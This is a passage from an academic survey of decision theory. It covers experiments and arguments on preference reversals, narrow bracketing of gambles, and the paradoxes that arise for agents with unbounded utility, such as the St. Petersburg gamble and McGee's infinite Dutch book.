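Random errors might also explain the overpricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic had rejected a model of random errors, but it assumed that people are equally likely to get the order of the prices wrong whichever bet they prefer. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* shows why they might not be. Suppose an inattentive person is equally likely to name any price between zero and the prize, which is £8 for the P-bet and £32 for the $-bet. Three times out of four, her price for the $-bet will be above £8, and so above any price she could give the P-bet. The rest of the time, the two prices are equally likely to be the higher one. She therefore prices the $-bet higher 87.5 per cent of the time, whichever bet she prefers.

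Braga then develops a model in which each person has a collection of preference rankings and draws one at random for every decision. Some collections would produce the usual imbalance between the two kinds of reversal, but he finds them hard to justify. They also can't explain why, in some experiments, repetition and feedback made the two kinds about equally common.

Braga's model also casts doubt on the usual measure of reversals, the share of P-bet choices that go with a higher price for the $-bet. Slips alone can inflate this share when few people truly prefer the P-bet. Like Berg and colleagues, Braga therefore questions Grether and Plott's observation that incentives made reversals stronger. He tests models against all four combinations of which bet people choose and which they price higher, instead of using that share.

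If errors were the main cause, most reversals should disappear when people answer each question several times and we compare their typical answers. Loomes and Pogrebna tested this with 184 people at the University of Warwick. The $-bet was a 25 per cent chance of £50, and the P-bet was an 80 per cent chance of £12. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each sure sum from £4 to £11, in whole pounds. Loomes and Pogrebna used the choices between bets and sure sums to estimate the sum that each person would choose over each bet half the time.

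The same people also valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions didn't mention buying, selling or prices, and the procedure rewarded accurate values in the usual way.

| | Values inferred from choices | Direct valuations (each person's median) |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the $-bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the P-bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
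| People making the predicted reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People making the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

Eighty-five people chose the P-bet all eight times, yet their median value for the $-bet was more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay. The £6.55 estimated from choices is probably somewhat too low, because the choices can't measure values far above £11. But people chose the $-bet instead of £11 only about 15 per cent of the time, too rarely for this underestimate to account for the whole gap.

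The direct valuations were also consistent. People who gave one $-bet a high value tended to give a similar $-bet a high value, with a rank correlation of 0.915. But the correlation between a person's direct value for the $-bet and the value inferred from her choices was only 0.165. If both tasks measured the same quantity with random error, repeating them should have brought the two values closer together.

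This is strong evidence against both circular preferences and random error as the main cause. It comes from a single pair of bets, but the inferred values also produced few reversals in an earlier experiment with a different pair. Ten of the 101 people in that experiment reversed, nine in the usual direction, and no reversal involved a difference of more than £1.50.

### Answering in probabilities

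If people overprice the $-bet because they have to answer in money, the overpricing should change when they answer in other units. Collins and James tested this with 60 people. In one task, the person starts with some cash and names the smallest chance of winning a prize that she would accept in exchange for the cash. The experimenters then draw a probability at random. If it is higher than the one she named, she swaps her cash for a gamble with that probability of winning the prize.

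Suppose a subject would give up at most $10 for a 50 per cent chance of $40, and at most $8 for an 85 per cent chance of $12. She should then prefer the first gamble to the second. Later, the experimenters make the first gamble slightly better and the second slightly worse, and she chooses between them.

Answering in probabilities instead of dollars made the usual reversal less common and produced the opposite one. For four of the five pairs of gambles, this design allowed only the usual reversal, which occurred in 21 per cent of responses, compared with 43 per cent when people priced similar bets in dollars. The fifth pair allowed only the opposite reversal, and 52 per cent of people made it, although nobody had done so with dollar prices.

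Collins and James attribute the remaining reversals to random choice, using a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing A over B is

[u(A) − u(A∧B)] / {[u(A) − u(A∧B)] + [u(B) − u(A∧B)]},

where u is expected utility and A∧B is the best gamble that is no better than A or B in its chance of paying at least any given amount. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and compares a 0.7 chance of $12, worth 8.4, with a 0.25 chance of $40, worth 10. A∧B is a 0.25 chance of $12, worth 3. She chooses the P-bet with probability 5.4/(5.4 + 7), or about 44 per cent. Her price for a bet is also random in this model, as if it came from many such choices between the bet and sure sums.

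| | Usual reversals: observed | Usual reversals: model | Opposite reversals: observed | Opposite reversals: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in dollars | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
| Answers in probabilities | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

Collins and James fitted the model to each person separately, and it fits answers given as probabilities fairly well but answers given in dollars badly. They conclude that the units of the answer and random choice together explain reversals.

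Besides changing the units, the new task started people with cash instead of a bet. It also didn't make people more rational in general, since they were more likely than with dollar prices to value a gamble below another with the same prize and a smaller chance of winning it. Collins and James also estimated each person's attitude to risk from each procedure, and found no correlation between the estimates. This makes it harder to explain people's behavior in both procedures with a single utility function.

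### Stable preferences with unequal noise

The most recent defence of stable preferences, *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026), starts from the fact that noise can differ between tasks. If choices are noisier than valuations, the share of people who choose the safer gamble can differ from the share who value it more highly, even if nobody's preferences change. The paper works out how far apart the two shares can be.

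Random-error explanations of preference reversals assume at least that errors are symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction. Each person then gives the answer that matches her true preference at least half the time, both when choosing between two gambles and when valuing them. If a share π of people truly prefer the safer gamble, at most π + (1 − π)/2 of people will choose it and at least π/2 will value it more highly. These limits differ by 1/2, so the two shares can't differ by more than 50 percentage points. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average and don't affect the size of the errors, both shares must be on the same side of one half.

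O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments. In 72 per cent of them, more people chose the safer gamble than valued it more highly, which is the usual pattern. The conventional test, which requires the two shares to be equal, rejected stable preferences in 67 per cent of the experiments. The test that requires both shares to be on the same side of one half rejected them in 20 per cent, and the 50-point test in 3 per cent.

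These results show only that many earlier experiments can't rule out stable preferences. The tests use only group totals, and many patterns of answers would pass them. Even so, Loomes and Pogrebna's data seem to fail the most permissive test. In their second experiment, 78 per cent of people usually chose the P-bet, but only 14 per cent gave it a higher median value than the other bet.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. When they used only group totals, the stricter of the two new tests rejected stable preferences in 12 per cent of 424 experiments. When they linked each person's answers and assumed that preferences and errors followed normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. These rejections might partly be due to those assumptions failing,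 since the valuations weren't symmetric around their average.

The differences also had no consistent direction. When people compared a sure sum with a gamble, they tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations if the gamble had two possible outcomes, but more cautious in valuations if it had three. When they compared two gambles with two outcomes each, neither task made them systematically more cautious. These results count against any simple rule that valuing a gamble makes people exaggerate its prizes, although few of these comparisons resemble the original pairs of bets.

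### Values with no exact size

Isaac Levi's theory of choice suggests a different reason why choices and prices disagree. He holds that a person's utilities or probabilities may be indeterminate, so that more than one utility or probability function is acceptable for her. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one acceptable combination of a utility function and a probability function. If several options are admissible, she may choose among them on secondary considerations, such as security against bad results.

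Suppose someone can't say whether she values every dollar equally or values money by its square root. For the 0.9 chance of $35 and the even chance of $100, this gives:

| | Sure sum as good as the bet, valuing dollars equally | Sure sum as good as the bet, using square roots |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet | $31.50 | $28.35 |
| $-bet | $50.00 | $25.00 |

Each bet is better on one of the two utility functions, so both are admissible. She might choose the P-bet because it is more likely to pay something. When she sets prices, she might worry about selling too cheaply and ask for the highest admissible sums, $50 and $31.50. This is a preference reversal, even though she has made no mistake and hasn't changed her mind.

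MacCrimmon and Smith similarly suggested in 1986 that people are unsure what a bet is worth and that the $-bet leaves more room for a high price. They noted that the imbalance might run the other way if people answered in probabilities. A 0.7 chance of £15 could be worth as much as a chance of £60 anywhere up to 0.7, while a 0.3 chance of £40 can't be worth more than a 0.3 chance of £60. David Butler and Graham Loomes tested this in 2007. Collins and James report that when people answered in money, 50 per cent of responses were usual reversals and 1 per cent were opposite ones. When people answered in probabilities, the figures were 5 and 18 per cent.

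Scale compatibility also predicts this kind of change, so the result doesn't show that values are indeterminate. Levi's account fits the steady gap between choices and valuations better than random error does, because a person can apply the same secondary consideration every time. But it explains a particular reversal only if we know which consideration she used in each task, and the choice experiments don't measure that.

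### A utility function behind the answers

Circular preferences, a misleading pricing procedure and random errors around stable preferences are all compatible with a literal utility function. Levi's account is incompatible with a single determinate utility function, though each function in the person's set could describe a real way she values things. The same incompatibility arises for Braga's random rankings if they come from different utility functions.

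The evidence most favours the view that people choose and price in different ways. This explanation is the hardest to reconcile with the literal reading, but a defender of that reading can say that the utilities are real and pricing distorts them. In support of this, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that the preferences behind choices and those behind valuations typically had a correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4, so the two tasks seem to have something in common.

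But the defender then needs a reason to trust choices over prices. Loomes and Pogrebna measure overpricing against choices because most theories are built on choices, but they take no position on whether choosing or pricing reveals true preferences. Since people price similar bets consistently, we can't dismiss their prices as careless. Someone might place a definite value on £12 and on £50 and still have no settled view of how a chance of one compares with a chance of the other. In that case her utility function is real, but which bet she prefers also depends on how she is asked.

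## Deciding one gamble at a time

People who reverse their preferences seem to use one method for choosing and another for pricing. But an agent that uses a single method throughout can still choose badly, even with a utility function and correct probabilities, if it applies the expected utility rule to each decision as if it were the only one. Economists call this narrow bracketing, and they call considering all the decisions together broad bracketing.

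Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions and told them to examine both before answering either. The percentages show how many chose each option:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | A: gain $240 (84%) | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Losses | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

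Seventy-three per cent chose both A and D, and only 3 per cent chose both B and C. But the results of the two decisions add up:

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | +$240 | −$760 |
| B and C | +$250 | −$750 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in each case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C. In a version with the amounts divided by 50, where one person in ten played for real money, 60 per cent of 126 people still made the mistake of choosing A and D.

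Unlike a Dutch book, A and D can turn out well. If separate draws settle the two gambles, D might lose nothing when B would also have paid nothing. B and C stochastically dominate A and D, meaning that they give at least as good a chance of reaching any total and a better chance of reaching some. If one draw settled both gambles, so that B won exactly when D lost nothing, B and C would pay $10 more than A and D whatever happened.

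### The rule applied twice

Tversky and Kahneman explained the choices partly by the way people value money and partly by the uneven weights they give to probabilities. The utilities are enough by themselves. Suppose an agent's utility for a gain is its square root, and her utility for a loss is minus the square root of its size. The expected utility rule then gives:

| Option | Expected utility |
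|---|---|
| A | √240 ≈ 15.49 |
| B | 0.25 × √1,000 ≈ 7.91 |
| C | −√750 ≈ −27.39 |
| D | −0.75 × √1,000 ≈ −23.72 |

She chooses A and D. If she applied the same function to the total from both decisions, with separate draws for B and D, she would rank the four combinations differently:

| Combination | Possible totals | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | +$1,000 (6.25%), nothing (37.5%), −$1,000 (56.25%) | −15.81 |
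| B and C | +$250 (25%), −$750 (75%) | −16.59 |
| A and D | +$240 (25%), −$760 (75%) | −16.80 |
| A and C | −$510 for certain | −22.58 |

So the combination of A and D is only her third choice when she considers the totals. Her preferences in each separate decision satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the axioms don't specify which decisions she should consider together.

### Which utility functions are safe

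Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker prove in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that an agent who decides on each gamble separately will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions unless she has constant absolute risk aversion.

In the proof, a gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the agent finds as good as the gamble. Its risk premium is its expected payout minus its certainty equivalent, which is how much the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. An agent has constant absolute risk aversion if adding the same sum to every payoff of a gamble never changes its risk premium.

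The square-root agent does not. Gamble B is just gamble D with $1,000 added to each payoff, but her attitudes to the two are very different:

| | Expected payout | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $250 | $62.50 | $187.50 |
| D | −$750 | −$562.50 | −$187.50 |

Suppose we offer her a choice between B and a sure $63, and another between D and a sure loss of $563. She takes the $63 and gamble D, which together give her a 25 per cent chance of gaining $63 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $937. The opposite choices would have given her a 25 per cent chance of gaining $437 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $563. She has passed up $374 in each case. By setting the sure sums closer to her certainty equivalents, we could bring the amount she passes up as close as we like to $375, the difference between the two risk premiums.

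The same construction works for any agent whose risk premium changes when a gamble shifts, not only for one who is cautious about gains and reckless about losses. An agent who is even slightly more cautious in one range than in another will give up more money to avoid a risk in one decision than she would have needed to give up to avoid the same risk in the other.

Among expected utility maximisers, constant absolute risk aversion requires a straight-line or exponential utility function. For a cautious agent, the function is u(x) = −e^(−rx), where r > 0 measures her caution. Adding a fixed amount c to every payoff multiplies every utility by e^(−rc), so it can't change which gamble she prefers. When two gambles X and Y are independent, the expected value of e^(−r(X+Y)) equals the product of the expected values of e^(−rX) and e^(−rY). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the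 certainty equivalent of the two gambles together is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. An agent who picks the option with the higher certainty equivalent in each decision therefore also gets the highest total certainty equivalent.

For example, if r is 0.001 per dollar, B is worth $172 to her and D is worth −$828. She chooses A and C, and would choose the same pair if she considered both decisions together.

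This protection doesn't cover gambles that depend on the same event. A slightly cautious agent of this kind may still give up a certain $20 for $18, as the woman does when she trades a bet on heads and a bet on tails for $9 each. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, note that the ordinary expected payout is the only valuation of this general kind that adds up for every pair of gambles. So an agent that decides separately about related gambles is safe only if it values every dollar equally, as the classical Dutch book theorem assumes.

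Mu and colleagues also answer a question Rabin and Weizsäcker left open, about agents who don't maximise expected utility. Under mild conditions, such an agent never chooses a dominated combination of independent gambles exactly when her certainty equivalent is a weighted average of those that agents with constant absolute risk aversion would have. The result also covers two people who decide separately for the same organisation, such as a bank's trader and the administrator who insures its building. Their combined choices are always undominated only if both have the same preferences of this kind. By the same reasoning, one person who is more careful with her savings than with her holiday money can choose a dominated combination, even if her absolute risk aversion is constant for each pot of money.

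The literal reading doesn't require people's utilities to have an exponential shape. Someone with exponential utility would be just as reluctant to risk $100 after becoming a millionaire as she was when poor. Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that such constant absolute risk aversion doesn't fit people's choices best, although they note that most estimates assume people ignore their income from outside the experiment.

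### How often people choose the dominated pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. The sure sums were a gain of £2.40 and a loss of £7.50, and the gambles were for £10. A day in advance, they announced a £22 payment for taking part, so that people might treat losses from it as losses of their own money.

| How people saw the decisions | People | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
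|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, for real money | 53 | 28% | 11% |
| Separately, for imaginary money | 44 | 34% | 9% |
| Separately, for imaginary sums 100 times larger | 48 | 54% | 8% |
| As one choice among the four combinations, for real money | 45 | 0% | 38% |

They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using imaginary money. Sixty-six per cent of those who saw the original pair separately chose A and D, but only 6 per cent of those who saw the combinations did.

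In one of their new pairs of decisions, people chose between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,100, and between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Half took the sure $1,500 and the risk of losing $1,000, which together pay $500 or $1,500 with equal probability. The opposite choices would have paid $500 or $1,600 with equal probability. Since no combination could lose money overall, people who took the risk to avoid a sure loss must have been considering that decision alone.

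Narrow bracketing can't explain one result from another pair of decisions. On average, about half of those who saw the two decisions separately chose the dominated combination, but 29 per cent of those who saw the totals also chose it. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

They estimated that people made about 89 per cent of the survey decisions separately. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, which is unlikely, but another comparison doesn't need that assumption. Two groups faced the same 16 possible combinations of choices, divided into decisions in different ways. People who considered everything together should have chosen the same way in both groups. Such people could account for at most 33 per cent of the choices, even if the only preference they shared was for more money over less.

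### Do people really decide separately?

Choosing A and D shows that someone hasn't combined the decisions properly, but it doesn't show that she considered each one alone. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed experiments that could provide evidence against either explanation. In one, 99 people divided tokens between assets that paid out in one of two equally likely states. Sometimes they made a single division, and sometimes two whose payoffs were added together. The same division problem appeared both alone and in a pair, and someone who brackets narrowly should answer it the same way each time.

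A pair of decisions could also reveal a dominated choice. In one decision, people divided 10 tokens between an asset that paid $1 per token in state 1 and another that paid $1.20 per token in state 2. In the other, they divided 16 tokens between assets that both paid $1 per token. Someone who splits her tokens in both decisions could do better by moving one token to state 2 in the first and one to state 1 in the second. Her total in state 1 would stay the same, and her total in state 2 would rise by 20 cents. She can therefore avoid wasting money only if she puts everything on one state in at least one of the decisions.

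Only 13 of the 99 people came within one token of doing this. By contrast, when any one division appeared again, about three-quarters of the 99 gave the same answer to within one token, though only 44 did so for every repetition.

Ellis and Freeman found similar behaviour when people divided money between two strangers, which involved no risk, and when they bought imaginary fruit that the experimenters exchanged for money by a known formula. Across the three experiments, 40 to 43 per cent of people passed the tests for narrow bracketing, at most 15 per cent passed those for broad bracketing, and the rest passed neither. Ellis and Freeman also classified each person by the model that best predicted their choices, allowing for the range of choices each model permits. They classified 73 per cent as narrow bracketers, 14 per cent as broad and 5 per cent as something in between. Narrow bracketing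 therefore seems to be the best simple description of most people, although many don't follow it exactly.

### Changes and totals

A defender of the protective claim can reply that the square-root agent has misapplied her utility function. On this view, she should assign utilities to complete outcomes, such as her total wealth or whole lives, and not to separate gains and losses such as "gaining $240", which are only parts of outcomes.

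Kahneman and Tversky (1984) consider this psychologically unrealistic. They argue that people normally think of small outcomes as gains and losses, and assign value to these changes more than to total wealth. If they are right, someone who takes people's utilities literally may have to accept that those utilities are for changes in wealth. But the square-root agent could still have avoided the dominated pair by adding up the changes from both decisions before assigning a utility to the total.

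Assigning utilities to wealth is not enough either. Suppose an agent has $2,000, her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, and she considers each decision as if it were the only one. Gamble B is worth about $213 to her, and D is worth about −$811. If we offer her B or a sure $210, she takes B. If we offer her D or a sure loss of $808, she takes the sure loss. Together, these choices give her a 25 per cent chance of gaining $192 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $808. The opposite choices would have given her a 25 per cent chance of gaining $210 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $790, which is $18 better in each case.

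So the reply works only if "total" includes the results of every other decision and risk the agent faces. In that form it seems correct. The expected utility rule applies to complete outcomes, and an agent who prefers more money to less and applies the rule properly never chooses a dominated combination. Narrow bracketing is then a misuse of the rule rather than a fault in it.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) shows that, for plausible levels of other risks, no theory lets an agent take those risks into account, respect stochastic dominance and still refuse small favourable gambles. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) gives an example in which accepting a coin toss to win $12 or lose $10 dominates refusing it. The background risk in the example has a standard deviation of about $3,500, comparable to uncertainty about a job or the price of a house.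 These results apply to Buchak's rule as well as to expected utility. If the agent who squares probabilities faces other risks that are large enough and of the right form, her refusal to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin toss is dominated.

### When an agent can't consider everything

Someone with 20 decisions, each between two options, has 2²⁰ combinations to compare, or just over a million. With 30 decisions there are more than a billion. She also doesn't yet know what her options will be in many of the future decisions that will affect her total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people need computational help to combine all the options even when choosing a portfolio of investments, and that the effort of looking for other ways to frame a decision can sometimes justify not looking for them.

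An agent can save effort by grouping related decisions and judging each group separately. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, prove that this protects her from dominated choices only within each group. If she considers her pension and house together but her insurance separately, the insurance risk can still combine with the other two into a dominated total. Merging groups always makes dominance easier to satisfy, but if gambles can be related in any way, only a single group containing every decision guarantees that she avoids a dominated total.

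Giving some weight to the total doesn't solve the problem either. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider an agent who maximises a weighted average of the expected utility of her total and the expected utilities of the separate results. Unless her utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, she will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions, however little weight she gives to the separate results.

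She could also decide on each gamble separately as if she had constant absolute risk aversion. That would protect her when the gambles are independent, but she would no longer be maximising her real expected utility.

For small stakes, a better method is to choose the option with the higher expected payout. She would then take B over A, because B's expected payout is higher, at $250. If her utility depends smoothly on her total wealth, a small gain or loss changes it almost in proportion to the amount, so she gives up very little by ignoring her aversion to risk. The expected payout of a combination of gambles is also the sum of their individual expected payouts, even when the gambles are related, so she can decide on each one separately without choosing a dominated combination.

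But this works badly for decisions about houses, careers or major insurance, where her caution matters. It can also fail when many small gambles depend on the same event. A thousand $10 bets on the same horse amount to a $10,000 bet, and she has to notice the connection before she can apply her utility function to the total.

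## Utility without an upper limit

Suppose an agent avoids every fault described so far. Her credences are coherent, she conditions on what she learns, she follows the expected utility rule, and she applies it to all her decisions together. She can still pay and get nothing in return if her utilities are unbounded, meaning that for any number, some outcome has a higher utility for her. Every outcome can still have a finite utility. *Trust in Bayes*, a post on LessWrong, points out that her utility doesn't have to rise in proportion to anything either. She might value each extra year of life less than the one before, as long as enough extra years would take her utility past any given number.

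### The St. Petersburg gamble

Nicolas Bernoulli described the standard example in a letter of 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the gamble pays 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n. Bernoulli's prizes were sums of money, so a person who values each extra coin less than the last can give his gamble a finite value. That solution isn't available if the prizes are amounts of utility:

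| First heads | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Toss n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

The expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet every prize is finite, and the gamble pays more than 1,000 only once in 512 plays on average.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that no outcome, finite or infinite, is exactly as good as the gamble, so we can't say it is worth an infinite amount of utility. A version of the gamble that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if none of them lands heads, is worth exactly n. The full gamble never pays less than this version and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n, whatever n is. But any outcome better than every finite prize would also be better than the gamble, because the gamble always pays a finite prize.

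In practice nobody can pay unlimited prizes. If a bank can pay at most 2²⁰ units, or about a million, the gamble is worth only 21. But the gamble's expected utility is still infinite if the agent has even a one-in-a-million credence that the bank's resources are unlimited, because each 1 in the sum becomes a millionth and there are still infinitely many terms.

### Swapping a ticket after seeing what it pays

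Suppose the agent holds ticket X for one St. Petersburg gamble, and ticket Y is for another, played with a separate coin. She learns that X has paid 16. Y still has infinite expected utility, so she gives up the 16 and pays a fee of 1 to get Y. She would do the same whatever X had paid, and even if the fee were a million. So before she learns X's result, it is certain that she will end up with Y minus the fee. Since X and Y offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, this is equivalent to the gamble she started with, minus the fee.

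The expected utility rule alone doesn't rank X above Y − 1, because both have infinite expected utility. We need a further principle, such as preferring the gamble that offers more when the odds are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule from Mark Colyvan that compares two gambles by averaging the difference between them in each state. Christopher Meacham extended the rule by first arranging each gamble's prizes from worst to best. Under the extended rule, X is better than Y − 1 by 1.

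This exchange isn't a Dutch book, because the agent doesn't lose in every state. Y is equally likely to pay more than X, the same, or less, so even after a fee of 1 she gains from swapping a third of the time. If X pays 2 and Y pays 1,024, for example, swapping leaves her 1,021 better off. The problem is that she is certain to replace her gamble with one she now considers worse. The sailor who was slow to accept good news could also foresee changing her mind, but only because she planned to break the rule of conditioning, which this agent follows.

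Russell and Isaacs describe a related case in which the agent does lose in every state. She knows that Y's owner will meet her, tell her what X paid and offer her Y − 100 in exchange for X. She knows that she will accept, whatever X paid. If she can pay 50 to cancel the meeting, she will, because she prefers X − 50 to Y − 100. But if she had gone to the meeting and refused the swap, she would have been 50 better off in every state. Like the agent who squares probabilities, she pays to avoid free information.

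Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, puts the two prizes in envelopes and blames a principle rather than the agent's preferences. The principle is that if you would prefer Y whatever X turned out to pay, you should prefer Y before you find out. But you would also prefer X whatever Y turned out to pay, so the principle implies that you should prefer each prize to the other, which is impossible.

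Chalmers traces the conflict to the way infinite sums behave. The expected gain from swapping combines infinitely many possible gains and losses, and neither the gains nor the losses have a finite total, so the result depends on how we group the terms. Every group is positive if we group them by what X pays, and negative if we group them by what Y pays. Any prize falls short of an infinite expectation, so wanting another try after seeing the prize is no reason to want one beforehand.

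### McGee's book

In 1999 Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book against agents with coherent credences and unbounded utilities. It needs infinitely many bets, because the finite Dutch book theorem guarantees that such agents are safe from any finite set. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. These are the first four bets, with payoffs in utility:

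| | Never tails (probability 0) | Tails on toss 1 (1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |

From the second bet on, the possible loss is one more than the possible gain on the previous bet, and the possible gain is one more than twice that loss. Every bet therefore has a positive expected utility, but an agent who takes them all loses 1 whatever happens. If the first tails comes on toss 4, for example, she wins 45 on bet 4 and loses 46 on bet 5. The expected utilities of the separate bets add up to 2, even though taking all of them always yields −1.

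If she stops after four bets, she has a 1/16 chance of winning 45 and a 7/8 chance of losing 1, and otherwise breaks even. This gamble has an expected value of about 1.94. She can profit only on the last bet, and each further bet cancels that profit and offers a larger but less likely one. If she takes all the bets, there is no last one, so she never makes a profit.

In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild explains why the Dutch book needs unlimited payoffs. In his version, every bet has an expected value of 1, so the first n bets have an expected value of n, yet the whole set loses 1 for certain. If there is a fixed limit on how much the agent could be ahead or behind after any number of bets, the expected value of the first n bets approaches that of the whole set as n grows. Favourable bets then can't add up to a sure loss. This holds if the agent's credences also add up correctly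 over infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities.

Arntzenius and colleagues doubt that unbounded utility causes the problem. They divide each bet among many people, so that nobody can lose more than 1 or win less than 2. Each person then has a favourable bet even if their utility is bounded, and the exploiter is still certain to collect 1 from the group. But this problem is different, because no single person in the group accepts a sure loss.

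### Satan's apple

Their main defence of the agent starts from a different puzzle. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. She does better to take piece 1 whatever she does about the others, since one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she has to leave.

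Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should compare whole sets of pieces. Taking a million is better than taking none, but taking every piece is worse than taking none. No set is best, because she could add one more piece to any finite set. They say the same about McGee's bets. Accepting some finite number is better than accepting none, and an agent who finds each bet favourable needn't find the infinite package favourable. Dutch books made of infinitely many bets therefore do not show irrationality.

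If Eve decides about one piece at a time, it matters whether she can bind herself, that is, make a choice now that fixes what she will do later. If she can, she could commit herself to taking the first million pieces and no more. Binding herself is more than being resolute, because a resolute chooser could still change her mind. If Eve cannot bind herself, she has every reason to take piece 1,000,001 when she reaches it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is then rationally required to take every piece, provided she is sure that taking one never influences whether she takes later ones. On their view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

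They apply the same defence to a case with only two choices. Two lottery tickets each pay a power of 2, with odds set so that whatever one ticket pays, the other has a higher expected payout. If the first ticket pays $8, for example, the second pays $16 with probability 3/7 and $4 with probability 4/7, or about $9.14 on average. Two friends who share their winnings sit in separate rooms. One learns what the first ticket pays, and can pay a cent to receive the second ticket's value minus the first's. The other learns what the second ticket pays and gets the reverse offer. Both accept, the two differences cancel, and together they lose two cents. The friends could have avoided this loss only by committing themselves in advance.

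Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against this defence, on which a disaster never counts against a decision rule if binding would have prevented it. He shows that accepting it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. The agent with circular preferences could use the same defence, since she too would keep her money if she could bind herself to refuse every offer.

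Russell and Isaacs separate the two parts of the defence. Eve has no best option, and this seems to excuse an agent who faces McGee's bets, but it doesn't excuse the agent who pays 50 to cancel a meeting. She has only three courses of action, and going to the meeting and keeping X is better in every state than paying. Defending her requires saying that each of her choices is reasonable when she makes it and that nothing more is required. That would also excuse agents who fall for finite money pumps, so anyone who relies on it loses one of the main arguments for expected utility.

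### Theorems against unbounded utility

Russell and Isaacs therefore blame the agent's preferences. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that if an agent prefers B to A on each of finitely many suppositions, one of which must be true, she should prefer B to A. They extend it to infinitely many suppositions, which gives the principle that Chalmers rejects. They argue that the reasons for the finite principle support the infinite one almost equally well. An agent who violates it pays for courses of action that are worse in every case, and avoids free information. She would also rather not follow the advice of a friend who shared her credences and utilities and had seen what X paid, which would always be to swap.

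The corresponding version of Independence rules out the St. Petersburg gamble. The gamble is better than each of its prizes, so if every prize is replaced with a new ticket for the same gamble, each replacement is an improvement and the new gamble should be better than the original. But the new gamble gives the agent a St. Petersburg ticket whatever the coin does, so it is no different from the original, which would then have to be better than itself.

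The full theorem allows slightly more than bounded utility. An agent can satisfy the principle while thinking a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to any chance of the park. But she can't regard each prospect in an infinite series as at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed starting point.

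Other theorems reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. Russell and Isaacs mention a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. It shows that unbounded utility conflicts, given some modest-looking further assumptions, with the idea that only the probability of each prize matters. A simple example illustrates the difficulty. Toss another fair coin and use it to make two new tickets from X:

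| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Twice what X pays | 2 |
| Second ticket | 2 | Twice what X pays |

Each ticket pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on, so each is a St. Petersburg gamble. An agent who cares only about the odds of each payoff should be willing to swap either one for a ticket that pays whatever X pays. But if she holds both and swaps both, she gives up 2X + 2 and gets 2X, so she loses 2 units in every state. She does this only if she judges each swap separately, but judging them separately would be harmless if the expected utilities were finite and the payoffs added up.

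Zachary Goodsell in 2021 and Russell in 2023 published further proofs. According to *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, another LessWrong post, they construct sequences of gambles for which their assumptions together contradict transitivity.

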